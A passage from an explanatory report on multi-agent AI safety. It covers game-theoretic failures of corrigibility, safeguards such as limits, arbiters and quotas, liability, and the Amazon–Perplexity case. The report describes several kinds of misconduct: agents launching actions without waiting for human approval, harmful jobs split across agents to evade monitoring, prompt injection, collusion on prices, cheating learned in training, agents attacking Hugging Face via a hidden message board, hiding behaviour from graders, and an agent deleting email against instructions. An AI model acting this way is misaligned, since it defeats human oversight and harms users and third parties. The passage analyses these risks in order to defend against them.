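Anderson argues that many safety properties don't compose, meaning that a group of agents can lack a property that every member has. A group can also have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. Attackers have already exploited this by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and giving each to a different agent. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent separately failed to catch such attacks, and Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically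 than the same model did alone.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved a version of the claim for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. It doesn't know whether its action would help or harm. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when

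|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how error-prone the human is. An uncertain agent with a reliable overseer waits, while a confident agent with an unreliable one doesn't.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for one firm, and a manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the payoffs that agent 1 and agent 2 expect:

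| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching, since 0.41 is more than 0.39. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, since 0.10 is more than 0.03. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch without asking. By waiting, an agent would risk letting the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. When both launch, each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

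The failure can occur even when agents are more than just barely willing to wait alone, as they are in this example. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other agent acts, an agent's choice depends on how much its own action adds to the joint result. If each agent in the same campaigns expects its own to earn m and the other's to lose m, their formula implies that both agents wait alone for any m up to 0.5, yet launching together is an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3.

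Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents that would wait alone also wait in a group of any size, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Two assistants booking tables in different towns come close to meeting this condition, but two that are trying to book the same tables don't. Agrawal and colleagues report that corrigibility can fail in groups under many other ways of combining the values. The failure also depends on the overseer making mistakes, because if the human always chose the best available outcome, waiting would never be worse than acting.

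The formal model has two agents that share one overseer and one true payoff, choose at the same time and can't communicate. They disagree only about which actions will help. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example of agents with different principals, in which two nations' systems respond to a cyber threat. Each side gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting together and acting together are both equilibria. A system expects to do better by acting only if it thinks the probability that the other will act is above two thirds.

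## Choosing safeguards and assigning responsibility

Each nation's system would have less reason to act first if it knew that the other had to wait for human approval. A rule that binds both systems can provide that assurance, which better training of one system can't. Most safeguards for encounters between agents likewise change what the agents can do, know or gain. Each safeguard addresses some failures but can make others worse.

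| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity and reputation | Defectors returning under new names | Collusion between sellers who recognise one another |
| Limits on spending, promises and disclosure | Bad bargains, leaks and the damage from prompt injection | Missed deals |
| Escalation to a human | Clashes of instructions, irreversible mistakes | Delay and careless approval |
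| Binding commitments | Social dilemmas | Threats and cartels |
| Mediators | Failed bargains, leaked price limits | Hidden bias in the mediator's rule |
| Charges and quotas | Overuse of shared resources | Exclusion of people who can't pay, fake accounts |
| Rewards for others' outcomes | Selfish learning in social dilemmas | Exploitation and collusion |

### Identity and reputation

A verified identity ties an agent to a person or company that others can hold to account. IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other*, which relays a law firm's analysis of academic work, describes trusted intermediaries that would certify that an agent belongs to a human while protecting that person's privacy, and compares them to SIM cards for phones. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym per community that they cannot replace. Either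 system makes it more likely that others will recognise a defector, and restraint between strangers depends on that recognition.

The support for this comes from theory and Kamei's experiments with people, not from trials with agents on the web. A verified name can also mislead. IDM warns that scammers could take over someone's agent and deal with others under its owner's authority, which would damage the victim's record. A provider can replace the model behind a name, so a record should show which model it was built with and count for less after a change. Testimonials are easy to fake, as the three accounts that vouched for one another on Microsoft's platform showed. Completed payments are better evidence because faking them costs money.

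Lasting names can also help sellers keep prices high. Shops' agents that recognise one another can collude by punishing any shop that cuts its price. A hotel that recognises a returning customer's agent can remember what the agent paid last time and ask for at least as much. If agents used a different pseudonym in each marketplace, sellers would find it harder to pool such records, but each hotel could still keep its own.

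### Limits and approvals

Users can also limit the harm an agent can do. Stewart Gloster and colleagues suggest permissions that the agent must request, permissions that expire, and an extra confirmation before high-impact transactions. A limit that exists only in the prompt is weak, as one of their examples shows. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. A mail tool without a delete function would have prevented the deletions whatever the model did.

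The same approach works for secrets. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that holds private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant text in the content that makes the agent send them the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this. For example, a restaurant assistant could read reviews in a separate process that has no access to the diner's details and returns only a score for each restaurant. A fake review could still distort the score, but it couldn't make the assistant reveal the diner's address.

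Spending limits need similar care. A cap of 100 dollars per purchase still allows ten purchases at 99 dollars, so the user also needs a daily cap. To limit its agent's promises, a hotel could let the agent discuss any discount but announce that an offer is binding only if it carries a code from the hotel's booking software. These limits contain damage more reliably than they prevent it, as with the malicious message on Microsoft's platform. They also make the user miss some good deals, since an assistant with a cap of 100 dollars can't book a room at 105 dollars that its user would gladly have paid for.

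The user can recover such deals by approving exceptions. SIPRI reports that AI laboratories already use "circuit breakers", which call for a human when an agent crosses a set threshold. The right threshold depends on how well people check. Suppose the agent makes a mistake with probability p, the mistake costs L, the user catches a share h of the mistakes they review, and each review costs the user c in time and trouble. Asking is then worthwhile if

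p × h × L > c

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being a mistake (p), the user has a 50% chance of catching a mistake when asked (h), and asking costs 1 dollar (c). The agent should then ask only when a mistake would cost more than 100 dollars. If frequent requests make the user careless and h falls to 10%, the threshold rises to 500 dollars. An agent that asks about everything can therefore protect its user less well than one that asks only about large or irreversible actions.

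### Binding commitments

Two agents may both be willing to cooperate if each can rely on the other. In the restaurant game, suppose the booking site offers the assistants a contract that takes effect only if both sign, after which the site refuses either of them a second table. An assistant loses nothing by signing, because its diner gets 3 instead of 2 if the other assistant signs, and 2 either way if the other doesn't. Holding one table each becomes an equilibrium outcome even if the assistants meet only once and are anonymous.

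Commitments that don't need the other side's consent are more dangerous. In the version of the game where restaurants cancel everything if both assistants hoard, one assistant can publicly and irrevocably commit to hoarding. The other then gets 0 if it also hoards and 1 if it doesn't, so it does better not to hoard, and the first gets 4. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, neither diner eats. Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and suggest limiting agents' power to commit as one direction for research.

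A platform could respond by enforcing only commitments that the other side accepts, but it would also have to check whether a contract harms anyone who didn't sign it. Competing sellers, for example, would accept a contract to keep prices high. Such a contract would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from undercutting the price floor it proposed in Vending-Bench Arena.

Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a deposit. Schroeder de Witt notes that they don't yet scale to frontier models. They can enforce particular actions, such as a payment, but can't yet guarantee how a large model will otherwise behave.

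### An arbiter with sealed limits

A mediator can help two agents reach a deal without showing either one the other's limit. The IT company Cognizant has built one from ordinary code rather than a language model. In Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, describes how this "arbiter" handles a hotel booking:

1. The buyer states the dates, the number of guests and the highest acceptable price.
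2. The hotel submits a sealed bid.
3. The arbiter applies fixed rules to decide whether a deal is possible.
4. The buyer gives separate approval before any money moves.

The agents still find each other and talk, but nothing they write can change the arbiter's rules. The arbiter also restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking, because an agent could otherwise keep changing its offer until it found the hotel's minimum price.

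The fixed rules don't make the agents report honestly. Suppose the buyer will pay up to 120 dollars, the hotel will accept as little as 90, and the arbiter sets the price halfway between their sealed figures. If both report their true limits, the price is 105 and each side gains 15. If the buyer instead reports 100 and the hotel still reports 90, the price falls to 95 and the buyer gains 25. Each dollar the buyer takes off its report saves it 50 cents, as long as the report stays at or above the hotel's figure.

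The buyer doesn't know that figure, so understating its limit is a gamble, but it can be a good one. If the buyer's agent believes that the hotel's figure is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 140, a report of x between those two numbers has an expected gain of

[(120 − x/2)(x − 60) − (x² − 3,600)/4]/80

The buyer's expected gain is largest when x is 100. It is then 15 dollars, compared with 11.25 for an honest report of 120. But the sale now fails whenever the hotel's figure is between 100 and 120, which is a third of the cases where a deal was possible. The hotel has a matching reason to overstate its minimum. If it reports 110 while the buyer reports 100, the sale fails and they lose a surplus of 30 dollars.

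A different rule can remove the incentive to lie. If the arbiter fixes the price at 105 dollars in advance and asks each side only whether its limit allows it, neither can change the price by lying. But a buyer with a limit of 120 and a hotel with a minimum of 110 would then miss a deal worth 10 dollars. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this trade-off is unavoidable under broad conditions. When each side's limit is private and it is uncertain whether a deal is possible, no voluntary scheme that runs without a subsidy can make both sides honest and also complete every worthwhile sale.

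The seal is also imperfect under the split-the-difference rule. A buyer that reported 120 and gets a price of 105 can work out that the hotel reported 2 × 105 − 120 = 90. The buyer could then withhold its approval, ask for the next night and report 91. A block on repeated negotiations over identical bookings wouldn't prevent this.

Both parties also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter. Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus* describes a current dispute in which the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 state attorneys general accuse Amazon of telling advertisers that competing bids generally set what they paid, while adding undisclosed minimum prices. In a simple auction of that kind with bids of 10 and 4, the winner would pay about 4, but a hidden minimum of 9 would raise the price to 9. Advertisers could see what they paid, but not necessarily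 how Amazon had calculated it. Amazon disputes the allegations and says that its minimum prices reflect the value of the advertising space.

Cognizant has published its arbiter's source code, so outsiders can inspect the rule, but users also need proof that the operator is running that code. So far the evidence is the company's own demonstration, in which one booking succeeded and another failed because the buyer's limit was too low. The arbiter currently handles only price, so it would miss deals like the bike with delivery. Hodjat calls it a minimum viable implementation and invites developers to extend it to other terms.

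### Charges and quotas

Charging for each request would reduce the number sent when two assistants compete for a restaurant table freed by a cancellation. If the table is worth V to each diner and a request costs c, each assistant sends V/(4c) requests in equilibrium. For a table worth 4 dollars, each assistant sends 100 requests at one cent per request, but only 10 at ten cents.

Each assistant spends 1 dollar on requests at either charge for a 50% chance of the table. A quota of one request each gives the same chance for free. Better still, the site could collect requests for a minute after a table opens and draw one user at random, so that asking faster or more often doesn't help. But quotas and draws both work only if the site can tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise, a diner with ten accounts would have a 91% chance against a rival with one.

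A charge for using a resource that regrows has to cover the damage that the user doesn't bear. In the fishing simulation with five agents, a charge worth more than 0.6 tons for each extra ton removes the incentive to overfish, and larger groups need a higher charge. Quotas must also change with the supply. In Rehm's shrunken lake, an equal quota would have starved all five agents unless they also had a reserve.

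The experimental evidence for rules of this kind is weak, because the benefit that Rehm's agents got from writing their own rules could be due to chance. Charges also favour whoever can pay, so a restaurant that wants to treat diners equally should prefer a quota or a lottery.

### Rewarding agents for others' outcomes

A developer can change what an agent learns by adding the other side's payoff to its reward. In the one-evening restaurant game, suppose assistant 1 learns from V₁ + wV₂, where w is the weight on the other diner's evening. Its slope becomes −1 + 2w, so it learns restraint only if it values the other diner's evening more than half as much as its own diner's (w > 0.5).

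Another method, peer incentivisation, lets agents reward one another. When one assistant holds only a single table, its own diner loses 1 and the other diner gains 2. If each diner agrees to pay the other between 1 and 2 for this, both assistants learn to hold a single table, and the two payments cancel out. Hammond and colleagues call for research on scaling such methods to the most advanced models. The payments must be enforced, though, because a diner would do best by promising to pay and then not paying.

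Greedy agents can also easily exploit agents that value both sides equally, as in Piche and colleagues' experiments, so the method suits a company's own team of agents better than dealings with strangers. In a market, it can cause the harm directly, because shop agents that value one another's profits have a strong reason to keep prices high.

### The dilemma in training

Developers who try to train the agents themselves to behave well face a similar problem, because training against one failure can encourage another. Andon Labs' vending-machine tests suggested that Anthropic's training against adversarial agents had also taught Claude to cheat. Anderson adds that an agent trained to withstand exploitation may hold so firmly to its current goal that it also resists correction from the people in charge of it.

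Training an agent to defer has the opposite risk. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its written reasoning, one agent justified continuing because its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they were ready to follow others. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the group's hidden message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have encouraged misconduct that had started without it.

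Agents trained to cooperate may collude, and their messages may become harder for people to read if training rewards brevity. Scoring each agent by its contribution to a team can also encourage it to claim credit for others' work or hide its own so that others can't copy it. Adding a second model to grade conduct may not solve the problem, because if the bad behaviour still earns a high reward, agents have an incentive to learn a subtler version of it or hide it from the grader.

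Mythos 5's results with the lying scout and the hidden profile suggest that the dilemma isn't hopeless. Advantage Alignment also offers a partial way out, but the reciprocity it teaches also keeps prices high between shops. An agent that reciprocates well still has to recognise when people outside the conversation would object to the cooperation.

A developer should run the same tests after each change in training. The tests could expose the model to a colleague with a valid conflicting order, an impostor with no valid order, a harmful adviser, and a competitor proposing a price floor. A developer that reported only the results with the harmful adviser might present a more aggressive model as a safer one.

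### Who answers for an agent's act

Some failures will get past every safeguard, and someone then has to bear the loss. Agency law already covers people who act for others, such as estate agents. A deal binds the principal if it is within the human agent's authority or, in many legal systems, if the other side reasonably believed it was. Clubic points out that French law has regulated this relationship since 1804 and forbids agents to exceed their authority.

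An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe duties or pay damages, but courts can hold its user to deals the agent makes. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two pieces of software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. A traveller whose assistant books a room at 105 dollars should therefore expect to owe that amount.

The answer is less clear if the assistant books at 140 when its user had set a limit of 120. The hotel could reasonably claim it had no way of knowing the limit. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would help settle the dispute, but if the hotel could read it, the hotel would learn the user's limit before the negotiation. An arbiter or payment company could instead hold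 the document and confirm only whether a given price is allowed.

A company has a weaker case for disowning an agent that it uses to serve customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions" (quoted in IDM), but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. The customer was also a human who had relied on wrong information, and a court might decide differently if a customer's agent had used prompt injection to obtain a promise from the chatbot.

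A sensible first question is who could most easily have prevented the loss. This is a policy consideration, and courts may decide differently.

| What went wrong with the hotel booking | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The traveller typed a limit of 210 instead of 120 | The traveller, as principal |
| The hotel's agent promised a discount that the hotel doesn't offer | The hotel, as operator |
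| The assistant's software failed to enforce the limit | The assistant's provider |
| The model obeyed an instruction hidden in a review | The model's developer and the assistant's provider |
| The booking site charged a price that broke its own published rule | The site, as platform |

This works poorly when no single agent caused the harm. If 100 assistants overload a booking site, each may have added 1% of the traffic, and stopping any one of them would not have prevented the overload. Hammond and colleagues list diffuse accountability and liability for multi-agent harms as open issues. The site can prevent this kind of harm with a quota far more easily than a court can divide the blame afterwards.

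Product liability law makes developers liable for only some harms. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, so people can claim against the developer for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a room.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to enter

The most closely watched case about AI shopping agents concerns whether they may enter an online store. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued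 in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 it won an order temporarily barring the assistant from its site.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, but only the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was legally a tool, not a person. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

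The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a store directly, and that stores can still enforce their terms of service as contracts. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court as saying that it did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). A developer may also face claims from its own users. *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) reports a proposed class action alleging that Comet collected browsing histories from people who had opted out.

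Neither Amazon nor Perplexity has won the case. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

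Perplexity defends open access by arguing that an agent inherits the permissions of the person it serves, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, customers who may compare prices and place orders themselves should be able to use software to do so. The appeals court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of people who merely used an AI browser. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Digital-rights and civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU, filed briefs against Amazon's position.

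Supporters of open access also suspect Amazon's motives. Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Perplexity says Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements. Excluding agents can also make customers pay more. If Amazon sells an item for $40 and every other shop charges $50, a customer whose agent can't use Amazon pays $10 more or has to search by hand.

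Amazon's best arguments are about security and consent. In September it also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A store also has to handle the traffic, fraud and disputed orders that agents bring, and it can stop a misbehaving population of agents faster than their separate owners can.

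These arguments justify conditions on entry better than they justify a complete ban. A store could admit agents that identify themselves, stay within a request limit and never hold a customer's password. If it refused an agent that met these conditions, its reasons would probably be commercial. A refusal does little damage when the store is small, because customers can go elsewhere, but a dominant store can determine which assistants are worth having by refusing some of them.

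A duty to identify agents also works badly if stores are allowed to turn away every agent that complies. Perplexity kept its assistant unlabelled when a label would have let Amazon block it, and other developers would have the same incentive. Agents are more likely to identify themselves if stores admit those that do.

### Who is writing the standards

Private companies are writing many of the first rules. Clubic, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiating standards for its agents and has consulted law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Its staff want to settle when an agent should return to its user, and how to make it cautious about the other side's AI but not excessively so. Anthropic declined to comment, and the report rests on unnamed sources. The standards would cover only Anthropic's agents, which may meet others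 that follow no such rules.

Public agencies have begun with identity and technical standards. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on a proposed project about how agents identify themselves and prove their authority. In July the French competition authority called for open standards in agentic commerce, so that no dominant company could dictate the rules. Clubic reports that the authority also relayed several companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with one another might collude. A common standard helps small firms take part, but if it made every seller's prices and past behaviour easy to read, it would also help sellers monitor one another.

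No company can test standards for conduct alone. SIPRI proposes secure, neutral environments where models from different providers can interact, and suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the international network of AI safety institutes and industry bodies could coordinate them. Testers could then check, for example, whether an agent built to Anthropic's negotiating standards still gets its user a fair price from a competitor's agent that follows no such standards.
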